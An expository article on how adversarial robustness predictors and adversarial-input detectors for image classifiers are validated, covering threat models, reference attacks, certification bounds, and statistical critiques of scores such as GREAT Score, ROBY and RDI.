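# How predictors of adversarial robustness and detectors of adversarial inputs are validated

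## What is being validated, and against what

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier then assigns the photograph to the wrong class.

A robustness predictor is a score meant to estimate, without a full attack, how well a model would withstand attacks or how easily an attacker could alter a particular input to fool it. An attack detector is meant to distinguish manipulated inputs from ordinary ones. Researchers usually validate both tools by running an attack, called the reference attack, treating its results as the truth, and measuring how well the tool's scores agree with them. Whether this method is sound depends on what "robust" means and how much an attack can establish about robustness.

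### The threat model

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only with respect to a specified attacker. The description of that attacker is called the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the main concern is malware being classified as harmless, since nobody gains by having a harmless program flagged. A white-box attacker knows the model's full design and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most query it. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

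The attacker's capabilities need a numerical limit, which for images is usually a ball of radius ε in an Lp norm, so the attacker may add any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The L∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value, while the L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in one corner of the picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with ε = 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. On the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, each may change by up to 8, which should leave the correct label unchanged. Real attackers have no reason to measure their edits this way, and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited". They defend it because it is exact and because a classifier that fails under it will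 almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### Robust accuracy, input margin, attack success rate

Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to input x, and y for the correct class. Robust accuracy is the share of n test inputs that the model gets right under every allowed perturbation:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\right]$$

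The input margin belongs to a single input. It is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision:

$$d(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}$$

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls an input non-robust at ε when its margin d(x) is at most ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose margin exceeds ε, so knowing the margins of all correctly classified inputs would give robust accuracy at every ε. The margin measures how far an input is from a change in the model's decision, whether or not that decision is correct, so a misclassified image may have a wide margin but adds nothing to robust accuracy.

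Attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which an attack achieves its aim, is often not equal to 100% minus robust accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, while *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by all inputs. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those. The success rate is 50% over the initially correct images, but 55% over all images if the ten original errors stay errors. Accuracy under the attack is 45%.

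The figure also changes with ε, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out, and with the number of attempts. Retrying matters a lot for language models because their replies to the same prompt vary. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts, even though the attack has not improved.

### Why nobody computes robust accuracy exactly

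Measuring ordinary accuracy takes one run of the model per test input. Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation δ, and there are infinitely many of these, so they can't all be tested by running the model.

The structure of the network helps a little. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive value through unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). If we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and the question is easy to answer. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The paper's test networks, prototypes for aircraft collision avoidance, had 300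 ReLU units each, and so up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Its algorithm still proved several properties of these networks, because many units do not matter for a given question.

Verifiers have improved a lot since then but still have limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of six convolutional networks trained to be certifiably robust. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier that later won the competition ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, and on 14.33% of the checks for the hardest network. The competition's vision transformers were cut down to two or three layers so that verifiers could handle them, and they classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The top two models on the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed are much larger and classified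 over 91% correctly.

The competition's organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the rules therefore require the tool reporting a violation to prove it by supplying the input that causes it, which the organisers then run through the network. They have no similarly quick way to check a claim that no violation exists.

### Attacks bound robustness from above, certificates from below

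An attack searches for a δ that works. Finding one shows that the input is vulnerable, but an attack can fail either because no such δ exists or because the search was poor. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that inferring robustness from a failed attack "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier". Some inputs that survive an attack would be broken by a better one, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Likewise, the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack finds is an upper bound on the input margin.

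Certification works from the other side, by proving that no allowed δ changes the answer. Complete verifiers try to settle the question outright. Incomplete ones save time by replacing the network with a looser approximation that is easier to bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also lists Lipschitz bounds, which cap how fast a network's output can change, and randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is only probabilistic. When a certificate fails to go through, the input may be vulnerable or the approximation may simply be too loose, a point that *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) makes about incomplete verifiers. So certified accuracy comes out too low, and the truth lies between:

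$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy for the same networks. For one CIFAR-10 network under L2 perturbations of up to 32/255, 63.5% of images are still classified correctly after an attack, and the paper's best verifier certifies 49%. True robust accuracy could be anywhere in that 14.5-point gap. An older verifier certifies 0.5% of images on the same network, which mostly reflects the verifier's limits. On a small network for handwritten digits, trained so that its output changes slowly with its input, the two bounds meet at 84.5%, so robust accuracy on those images is known exactly.

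Croce and colleagues report only attack results on their leaderboard, because the upper bounds that attacks give on robust accuracy are typically much tighter than certified lower bounds. That seems the right choice for large models. However, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high figure may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation cannot distinguish the two. The best-known cause of misleadingly high figures is gradient masking. Most attacks follow the model's gradients, which give the direction in which small changes to the input raise its error. Some defences make those gradients useless, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

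### The attacks that serve as references

The same few attacks recur in this literature.

- **FGSM** (Fast Gradient Sign Method) computes the gradient once and takes a single step in the direction that raises the model's error.
- **PGD** (Projected Gradient Descent) takes many smaller steps from a random starting point, returning to the ε-ball whenever it leaves.
- **Carlini-Wagner** looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising an objective chosen to suit the attacker's goal.
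- **DeepFool** treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current point, solves that simpler problem, and repeats.
- **FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) also minimises the size of the perturbation, and aims for the closest point across the decision boundary.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs only black-box access.
- **AutoAttack** runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that have survived so far: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, then FAB, then Square Attack.

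FGSM, PGD and Square Attack search within a fixed ball around each input and return a success or a failure. Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and FAB return a distance, so they are the natural reference for input margins. AutoAttack became the usual standard for robust accuracy after it was used to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that the re-evaluation found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case.

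### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

**Predicting a model's robustness** means giving each model one score. *Auto-ART* describes one such score, RDI, which uses no attack, measures how inputs separate in the model's internal features, and runs about thirty times faster than PGD. The score is validated against each model's accuracy under attack, and it has to reproduce either that accuracy or the models' ranking by it. The task has a positive class only if somebody sets a threshold, such as 50% robust accuracy, and asks which models meet it.

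**Predicting which clean inputs are vulnerable** means scoring each unperturbed input. The positive class is the non-robust inputs, those within a distance ε of the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues use the logit margin as the score, which is the gap between the model's two highest logits. Computing it takes a single pass through the network, whereas attacking every new image would be far too slow for a system in live use.

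For **detectors of adversarial inputs**, adversarial examples are the positive class and ordinary inputs are the negative class. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), a framework for testing detectors, discards any altered image that fails to fool the classifier, so its positives are all successful attacks.

A vulnerability predictor should flag a clean photograph that lies close to the decision boundary, but an attack detector should not. A good result on either task is not evidence about the other, even when papers on the two tasks both use the word "detection" and report the same statistics.

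The reference attack is also used differently in the two kinds of test. Someone testing a detector uses the attack to make the manipulated images, so they know which images are manipulated, but the detector may not respond the same way to images made by other attacks. When a vulnerability predictor is tested, the labels depend on whether the attack succeeds, so an image it fails to break is labeled robust even if another attack could break it.

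### How a validation runs

Nearly every validation has a score, a reference attack and a measure of agreement, as in Ngnawé and colleagues' study. They computed the logit margin for 10,000 test images on each model. They ran the FAB attack with no cap on perturbation size, so that it could reach the decision boundary for every image, and used the distances to the boundary as estimates of the input margins. They measured agreement with a rank correlation between the logit margins and these distances. They also used a distance threshold of 8/255 to separate vulnerable from robust images, and tested how well the logit margin distinguished the two groups.

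They also checked their reference margins. The share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 should match robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 models. But both figures are upper bounds, and AutoAttack contains a version of FAB, so the check shows only that the attacks agree, not that either has found the true margin.

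Once a threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, four counts describe the result. Take an invented test of an attack detector on 200 manipulated and 800 ordinary images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated (positive) | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Ordinary (negative) | 40 false positives | 760 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags by mistake:

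$$\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{180}{180+20}=90\%\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=\frac{40}{40+760}=5\%$$

Loosening a detector's threshold never reduces the number of inputs it flags, so neither the true-positive rate (the share of manipulated inputs flagged) nor the false-positive rate (the share of unmanipulated inputs flagged) can fall. A ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. The rates are calculated the same way for a vulnerability predictor, with "non-robust" in place of "manipulated".

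### What the results are for

Some people want to rank models, either to choose one or to see which training method works best. They need only the order, but small differences in robust accuracy can decide it. The top three CIFAR-10 entries that Croce and colleagues listed had robust accuracies of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The ranking also holds for only one ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε away from the leaderboard's value under the L2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

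Other users have to pass or fail a single model, and a ranking of models doesn't help with that. Suppose the requirement is 60% robust accuracy. If an attack reduces the model's accuracy to 55%, the model has failed, and further testing can't change that. If the attack leaves it at 65%, the model hasn't yet passed, because a stronger attack might bring it below 60%. Passing requires a certified accuracy of at least 60%. Even a predictor that reproduces attack results perfectly can therefore show that a model fails, but not that it passes.

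An operator who wants an alarm on a running system has to choose a single threshold, called the operating point. Ngnawé and colleagues have this use in mind when they mention reducing risk and monitoring operations. The relevant measures are the true and false positive rates at that threshold, weighed against the harm a missed attack would do and the number of false alarms staff can investigate.

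## The case for rank correlation: a predictor should order models correctly

A buyer choosing between models needs only to know their order of robustness. If a score that takes little compute ranks the candidates as a strong attack would, the buyer can run the attack on only the top two or three.

A predictor can be much faster than an attack. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, timed their predictor against AutoAttack on the same graphics card. For one of the larger networks, the predictor took 0.038 seconds per image and AutoAttack took about 61 seconds. For the 500 images they used, that is 19 seconds against about eight and a half hours. A predictor may also need less access to the model. Li and colleagues' score requires only the model's output probabilities, so they could score six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph and return only probabilities.

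Rank correlation also works when the predictor and the reference have different units. Some predictors give a distance and others a number without units, while the reference is usually a percentage. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but both rank the models, and the rankings can be compared.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Suppose n models have predictor scores x₁ to xₙ and reference results y₁ to yₙ. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

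$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Pearson's r ignores the steepness and height of the line fitted to predicted and measured robust accuracy. A predictor that overestimates every model's robust accuracy by exactly 20 points still gets r = 1. But r depends on the sizes of the gaps between models, so one extreme model can raise or lower it a lot. Some papers instead report R², which for a straight-line fit is r squared and so doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

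Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of values. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, it simplifies to:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of models. C is the number of pairs that the predictor and the reference put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

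Neither rank measure depends on how far apart the models are. Swapping two neighbours whose robust accuracies differ by 0.1 points lowers the correlation as much as swapping two that differ by 10.

ρ and τ can differ considerably for the same data. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) ranked 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by how well they kept their accuracy on images degraded by fog, noise and similar corruptions, and compared this order with the one its predictor gave. The two orders disagree on 7 of the 66 pairs of models, so τ = (59 − 7)/66 = 0.79, while ρ is 0.92. τ is easier to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the chance that the predictor correctly orders a pair of models picked at random, here 89%.

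None of the three measures gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which is the part a buyer cares about most.

### GREAT Score and its claim to be a certificate

Li and colleagues use a generative model, a network that produces artificial images, to make pictures of a stated class c. They run each picture x through the classifier and read its output p_k(x) for every class k, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score for one picture is the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, times a constant:

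$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\cdot\max\{\,p_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}p_k(x),\;0\,\}$$

If the classifier gives the correct class 0.8 and the next class 0.1, the gap is 0.7 and the score is 0.88. A misclassified picture scores zero. The model's GREAT Score is the average over 500 pictures and can't exceed √(π/2), about 1.25.

According to Li and colleagues, this average is also a certified lower bound on the average L2 perturbation needed to fool the model. That would be remarkable, since it takes only one pass through the network per picture and certifiers are hard to apply to large models. Their proof starts from a known kind of certificate, which divides the gap by the fastest rate at which the gap can change as the input changes. An earlier score called CLEVER is based on the same kind of certificate. That rate is hard to compute, so Li and colleagues instead use the general fact that if a function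 stays between 0 and 1, averaging it over standard Gaussian noise added to its argument gives a function that changes by at most √(2/π) per unit of distance. The generative model takes Gaussian noise as its input, so the fact seems to apply.

However, the bound applies to the wrong space. The noise goes into the generator, so the bound limits the effect of changing the generator's input, but an attacker changes the pixels of the generated image. The inequality in the proof adds the perturbation to the image without justification.

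Sharpening a classifier's outputs also shows that the conclusion is wrong. Sharpening moves the top class towards 1 and the others towards 0, which changes none of the classifier's decisions and so leaves every input margin unchanged. But it pushes the gap towards 1 on every correctly classified picture. By the formula, a network that is right on 95% of pictures and almost certain each time scores about 1.19, whether or not it was trained to resist attacks. A valid lower bound could not be that high for a network with tiny margins.

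Li and colleagues check the lower bound by showing that the score is smaller than the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, on 20 individual images and on average for every model. But that distance is only an upper bound on the true margin, so a score below it may still exceed the margin. The check could therefore have refuted the claim but can't confirm it.

GREAT Score can still be useful for ranking models, but it has to be judged for that purpose by its correlations. Li and colleagues compared its ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 models with that of the RobustBench leaderboard, using all the models with non-zero robust accuracy against L2 perturbations of size 0.5. They report a rank correlation of ρ = 0.66, although the averages they print give 0.62. One of the three models by Augustin and colleagues accounts for over a third of the disagreement, because it ranks 13th on the leaderboard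 and 2nd by GREAT Score. Choosing the model with the highest GREAT Score would give a robust accuracy of 76.25%, compared with 82.32% for the best model on the list.

Li and colleagues reasonably attribute such mismatches to the fact that GREAT Score measures margins, while AutoAttack measures accuracy at one fixed perturbation size, so the two need not agree perfectly. But the score should then agree better with a reference that also measures margins, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they ran on the same images. They report no rank correlation between the score and the distances from that attack. The averages in their table give ρ = 0.38, which is weaker than the score's agreement with the leaderboard.

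### Calibration on the models being ranked

The higher correlations come from a "calibrated" version of GREAT Score. The classifier's raw outputs must be mapped to values between 0 and 1, and the theory does not specify which function to use. Li and colleagues tried four functions, each with an adjustable temperature that makes the outputs sharper or flatter. They searched temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001, about 200,000 values, for the one that gave the highest Spearman correlation between GREAT Score and the Carlini-Wagner distances.

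With the best of the four output functions, ρ against the leaderboard rises to 0.90. It also rises from 0.37 to 0.69 against AutoAttack on the generated pictures and, going by the printed averages, from 0.38 to 0.77 against the Carlini-Wagner distances. With the other three functions, the correlations with the leaderboard are 0.71, −0.25 and −0.50. The 17 networks and their decisions are the same in every case, so the choice of output function alone determines whether the score ranks the networks well or tends to reverse their order.

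Li and colleagues report no held-out models, so it is unknown how well their tuned score would rank a new one. They chose both the temperature and the output function on the same 17 models they used to report the result. They tuned the temperature to match the Carlini-Wagner distances, not the leaderboard, so they didn't directly maximise the 0.90. But the two references are correlated (ρ = 0.75), and their published comparison of output functions uses correlations with the leaderboard and AutoAttack.

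That matters more here than for an ordinary tuning step, because calibration requires running a strong attack on every model in the comparison, which the predictor was meant to avoid. The predictor saves work only if the temperature carries over to new models, and a held-out test would show whether it does.

Calibration raises the score of one network, Ding2020MMA, from 0.112 to 0.909 without changing any of its decisions. The calibrated scores are also bunched near their maximum of 1.25. Nine of the 17 models score between 1.199 and 1.216, so their order depends on differences in the second and third decimal places, measured on 500 pictures. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error, but it is very loose, guaranteeing only that an average over 500 pictures is within about 0.8 of its true value at 95% confidence. In their experiments, the average varied much less than that.

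The ImageNet comparison covered five models and used the uncalibrated score. The text gives ρ = 0.8 against the leaderboard, but a table caption gives 0.9; the numbers in the table support 0.8. A random ordering of five models has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching a ρ of 0.8 or higher. The leaderboard also had no L2 results for ImageNet, so a score meant to bound L2 perturbations was compared with robust accuracy under L∞.

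### ROBY and RDI: how far apart the classes lie

A different family of predictors looks at a network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes for an image just before it decides on a class. If images of the same class sit close together and different classes sit far apart, an attacker should have further to go. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, built a score on this idea. Let c_k be the centre of the feature vectors of class k, and s_k their average distance from it. For each pair of classes, the algorithm in the paper computes

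$$\mathrm{ROBY}_{i,j}=s_i+s_j-\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert$$

then rescales the values and averages them over all pairs. A low ROBY means compact, well-separated classes and should go with a robust model.

Chen and colleagues tested ten undefended network architectures on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Pearson's r between ROBY and the success rate of PGD was between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the data and the norm. In every comparison, ROBY ranked all ten networks in exactly the same order as PGD did, so ρ = 1. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, r is only 0.89, largely because PGD fooled SqueezeNet 89% of the time and the next most vulnerable network 68% of the time. SqueezeNet is last in both rankings, so the size of that gap doesn't affect ρ.

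Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, judged ROBY much less favorably. They object, among other things, that ROBY rescales each network's pairwise values separately, so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. This removes the information needed to compare networks, since adding a constant to all of a network's pairwise values, or doubling them, leaves its final score unchanged.

Their replacement, the Robustness Difference Index, needs no such step. W is the average distance of images from the centre of their class, and B is the average distance of the class centres from their common centre:

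$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{B-W}{\max(B,W)}$$

With B = 10 and W = 6, the score is 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score should mean a more robust network. Song and colleagues group images by the class the network assigns, not the correct class, because they are interested in the boundaries the network learned.

They tested it on five image collections and a set of spoken commands. They used six undefended networks on each image collection, seven on Tiny-ImageNet, and five speech networks on the commands. For images, the reference was the average success rate of four attacks: PGD, RFGSM (FGSM from a random start, here repeated over many steps), Carlini-Wagner and Square Attack. They plot the results and print the values but give no correlation coefficients. The printed values give the following Spearman correlations, with the sign set so that 1 always means the intended order. The last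 column gives the correlation when the networks are ranked by their accuracy on unaltered inputs.

| Data | Networks | RDI | ROBY | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 1.00 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Spoken commands | 5 | 1.00 | −0.60 | −0.40 |

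RDI ranks all six networks correctly four times, and the chance of doing so even once by luck is 1 in 720. On the two hardest image sets, however, ordinary accuracy does as well or nearly as well and requires no extra computation. Song and colleagues define the attack success rate as errors divided by all attacked images, so an image that the network already got wrong seems to count as a success. This helps to explain why accuracy predicts so well on those two sets. On the other four, accuracy is a poor guide and RDI still gets the order right, so RDI also reflects something other than accuracy.

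ROBY's column shows that a predictor's first results may not hold up. Chen and colleagues had reported a perfect order on three of these collections, but Song and colleagues get correlations slightly below zero on the same three. This may be partly because the two groups' reference orders contradict each other. Both CIFAR-10 experiments name the same four architectures. From most to least robust, Chen and colleagues' L∞ attack orders them ResNet101, MobileNetV2, ResNet50, AlexNet. Song and colleagues' results order them AlexNet, ResNet50, ResNet101, MobileNetV2, which gives a ρ of −0.8 between the two. Each group trained its own networks and used different attack settings, and either difference could explain the reversal. In any case, these architectures had no stable robustness order for a predictor to recover.

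The reasoning behind both scores also has a gap, because they measure distances between feature vectors while an attacker changes pixels. Even if two classes are far apart in feature space, a tiny change to an image can move its features from one class to the other if the network amplifies the change enough. Neither score measures this amplification, so using them to compare networks assumes that it varies little between networks. That is more plausible for networks trained in the same way than for a mixture of ordinary and defended ones.

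### RDI's reference attack on CIFAR-10

Song and colleagues let the attacker on CIFAR-10 change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1. Their PGD takes 10 steps of 0.0025, so it can move a pixel by at most 0.025, a quarter of the allowed distance. A random start can place the pixel anywhere within the allowed range, but the search can still move it only 0.025 from there. RFGSM uses the same step size and number of steps.

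The results suggest that PGD's steps were too short on CIFAR-10, which weakened the attack. Square Attack beat PGD on all six CIFAR-10 networks by 1.6 to 6.8 percentage points, even though it ran for only 200 iterations. PGD should normally do better because it has full access to the network, while Square Attack can only query it. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where ten PGD steps can reach from the centre of the ball to its edge, PGD beat Square Attack on every network.

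The accuracies are also oddly high. An ε of 0.1 is more than three times the leaderboard's 8/255, and undefended networks usually keep almost no accuracy even at 8/255, yet between 9% and 27% of images survived PGD here. So the reference ranking, with which RDI correlates perfectly on CIFAR-10, probably reflects in part which networks are hard to attack using a search with short steps. It is hard to guess whether the order would hold under a proper attack, and there would be no order to predict if all six networks fell to nearly zero accuracy.

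Chen and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 has the opposite fault. They give a step size of 2 for a ball of radius 1. Under L∞, any pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore ends up at the edge of the ball after each step and clipping, so the search can't refine values between the extremes.

### Clustering in feature space

Ho and colleagues tested an idea close to the one behind ROBY and RDI before proposing an alternative. For 12 ImageNet classifiers, they measured how much the distances within classes overlap with the distances between classes. The overlap predicted robustness to fog, noise and similar corruptions poorly (R² = 0.27, τ = 0.48). This doesn't refute RDI, because corruptions are not attacks. But it does show that the simple distance measure predicted poorly across a varied set of models, which included small and large convolutional networks and two transformers.

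Their own predictor measures how well clustering algorithms recover the classes when given only the feature vectors of unaltered images. They ran two algorithms, one that sorts the vectors into a fixed number of clusters and one that cuts links between dissimilar vectors. For each, they computed the purity, which is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. The score is the product of the two purities divided by the model's ordinary accuracy. It is meant to predict the model's accuracy on altered images, also divided by its ordinary accuracy.

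This reached R² = 0.87 against corruptions, but only 0.66 against the adversarial attack DeepFool and 0.44 against FGSM, another attack. The two adversarial figures come from the favourable middle range of perturbation sizes (ε). When ε is very small, hardly any model loses accuracy, and when it is large, they all collapse. In both cases the models' accuracies are close together, so the correlation weakens even though the predictor hasn't changed. A correlation measured at a single ε therefore depends on how widely that ε spreads the models' accuracies.

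Dividing both quantities by the same accuracy is a weakness in the design. Two ratios with a shared denominator tend to correlate even when their numerators are unrelated, and Ho and colleagues do not report the correlation without the division.

### What a dozen models can establish

All of these correlations rest on few models. A standard way to see how much that matters is Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

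$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives an approximate 95% interval. For an observed correlation of 0.9, the interval is 0.74 to 0.96 with 17 models, and 0.09 to 0.99 with five. Applied to the published results it gives:

| Result | Models | Observed | Approximate 95% interval |
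|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score, CIFAR-10, uncalibrated | 17 | 0.66 | 0.27 to 0.87 |
| GREAT Score, CIFAR-10, calibrated | 17 | 0.90 | 0.73 to 0.96 |
| GREAT Score, ImageNet | 5 | 0.80 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| ROBY, CIFAR-10 under L∞ | 10 | 0.89 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| Clustering score, DeepFool | 12 | 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Clustering score, FGSM | 12 | 0.66 | 0.14 to 0.90 |

(The last two are square roots of the reported R².) These intervals are, if anything, too narrow. The method suits Pearson's r better than Spearman's ρ, for which the true intervals are somewhat wider. It also assumes that the models are independent draws from some population, which they are not. The 17 CIFAR-10 models come from papers by ten research groups, with four models from a single paper, and models from the same paper share training methods and often data. The interval for the calibrated score also does not account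 for the tuning.

### Which models go into the comparison

A correlation describes a predictor together with a particular set of models, and the choice of set can push it either way.

Mixing defended and undefended models can inflate rank correlation. Suppose five undefended models have robust accuracy near zero and five defended ones have around 60%. A score that separates the two groups but orders the models within each group at random will get an average ρ of 0.76 and an average τ of 0.56. It would look like a decent predictor, even though it would be no better than chance for choosing among the five defended models.

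Testing on a mixture of models can also reveal the flaws of a predictor that looks good within one group. Chen and colleagues calculated ROBY for their ten CIFAR-10 networks before and after adversarial training, the usual defence, which trains a network on attacked images. The score improved for nine of the ten, but only by 0.02 on average, while the undefended networks differed by up to 0.42. The adversarially trained ResNet50 went from 0.4138 to 0.4133 and still ranked behind four undefended networks. If adversarial training made these networks much more robust, as it normally does, ROBY would badly misorder a list that contained both kinds. Song and colleagues report that RDI rises with adversarial training in almost every case. That is the right direction, but it doesn't show that the score changes enough to order a mixed list correctly.

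Restricting the range of models lowers the rank correlation, whereas the mixture inflated it. Li and colleagues' 17 models run from 66% to 82% robust accuracy, and the weak ones are easy to spot. Among the nine best on the leaderboard, which lie between 76% and 82%, the calibrated score's correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.62 and the uncalibrated score's drops to 0.43. A buyer would be choosing among those nine. A more useful measure would be how much robust accuracy the buyer loses by choosing the model that the predictor ranks first. For the uncalibrated score, that loss was six percentage points.

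### Noise in the reference

The ranking a predictor is judged against is uncertain. Li and colleagues ranked ImageNet models by AutoAttack on 10,000 randomly chosen images, repeated this 100 times, and compared each ranking with the one from all 50,000 images. The rank correlation was 0.907 ± 0.0256. So a predictor that reproduced the 50,000-image ranking exactly would still score only about 0.91 on average when judged against 10,000 images, and a reader might wrongly attribute the shortfall to the predictor.

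Changing other details of the reference also reorders the models. The rankings from AutoAttack at ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.7 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have a correlation of 0.95. The correlation is 0.73 between the leaderboard's ranking on real test images and AutoAttack's ranking on 500 generated images. Sampling error may explain some of this reordering, because with 500 images it is about 1.5 percentage points for a model scoring near 87%, and 13 of the 17 models are within six points of each other on the generated images.

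Noise of this size also makes a perfect correlation harder to believe. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, PGD under L∞ fooled three of the networks 54.97%, 55.04% and 55.08% of the time. On 10,000 images, the lowest and highest of these rates differ by 11 images, while the sampling error of each is about 50 images. The results therefore don't establish which of the three networks is the most robust, but matching their order raises ROBY's ρ as much as correctly ordering networks whose rates clearly differ.

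## The case for absolute error: a predictor should give the right number

A safety requirement is usually a numerical minimum. Suppose the minimum is 60% robust accuracy, and four models have 42%, 51%, 55% and 63%. A predictor overestimates each by 10 points, giving 52%, 61%, 65% and 73%. The predictions preserve the models' order and the gaps between them, so Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ and Pearson's r all equal 1. But anyone relying on these predictions would approve three models when only one meets the requirement.

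Someone who has to pass or fail a model therefore needs a predictor whose values are close to the real ones, so the predictor's error should be measured in percentage points.

### Three measures of error

Write ŷᵢ for the predicted robust accuracy of model i and yᵢ for the reference value. The three usual measures are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean signed error (MSE is already taken, for the mean squared error, so ME here):

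$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|\qquad \mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}\qquad \mathrm{ME}=\frac1n\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)$$

In the example, all three equal 10 points. MAE and RMSE differ when the errors vary in size. A predictor that is off by 5 points on each of four models has an MAE of 5, and so does one that is exact on three and off by 20 on the fourth. The first has an RMSE of 5 and the second has an RMSE of 10, because squaring gives the large miss more weight.

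Neither measure shows whether the predictions were too high or too low. If the predictor had been ten points too low on every model, its MAE would still be 10, but the user would have rejected all four models, including the one that meets the requirement. Overestimating robustness is worse, because the user then deploys a model that an attacker can fool half the time as though it met the requirement. An overestimate is also less likely to be caught before deployment, since a developer who is told that a model passes has less reason to check by running the full attack than one who is told that it fails.

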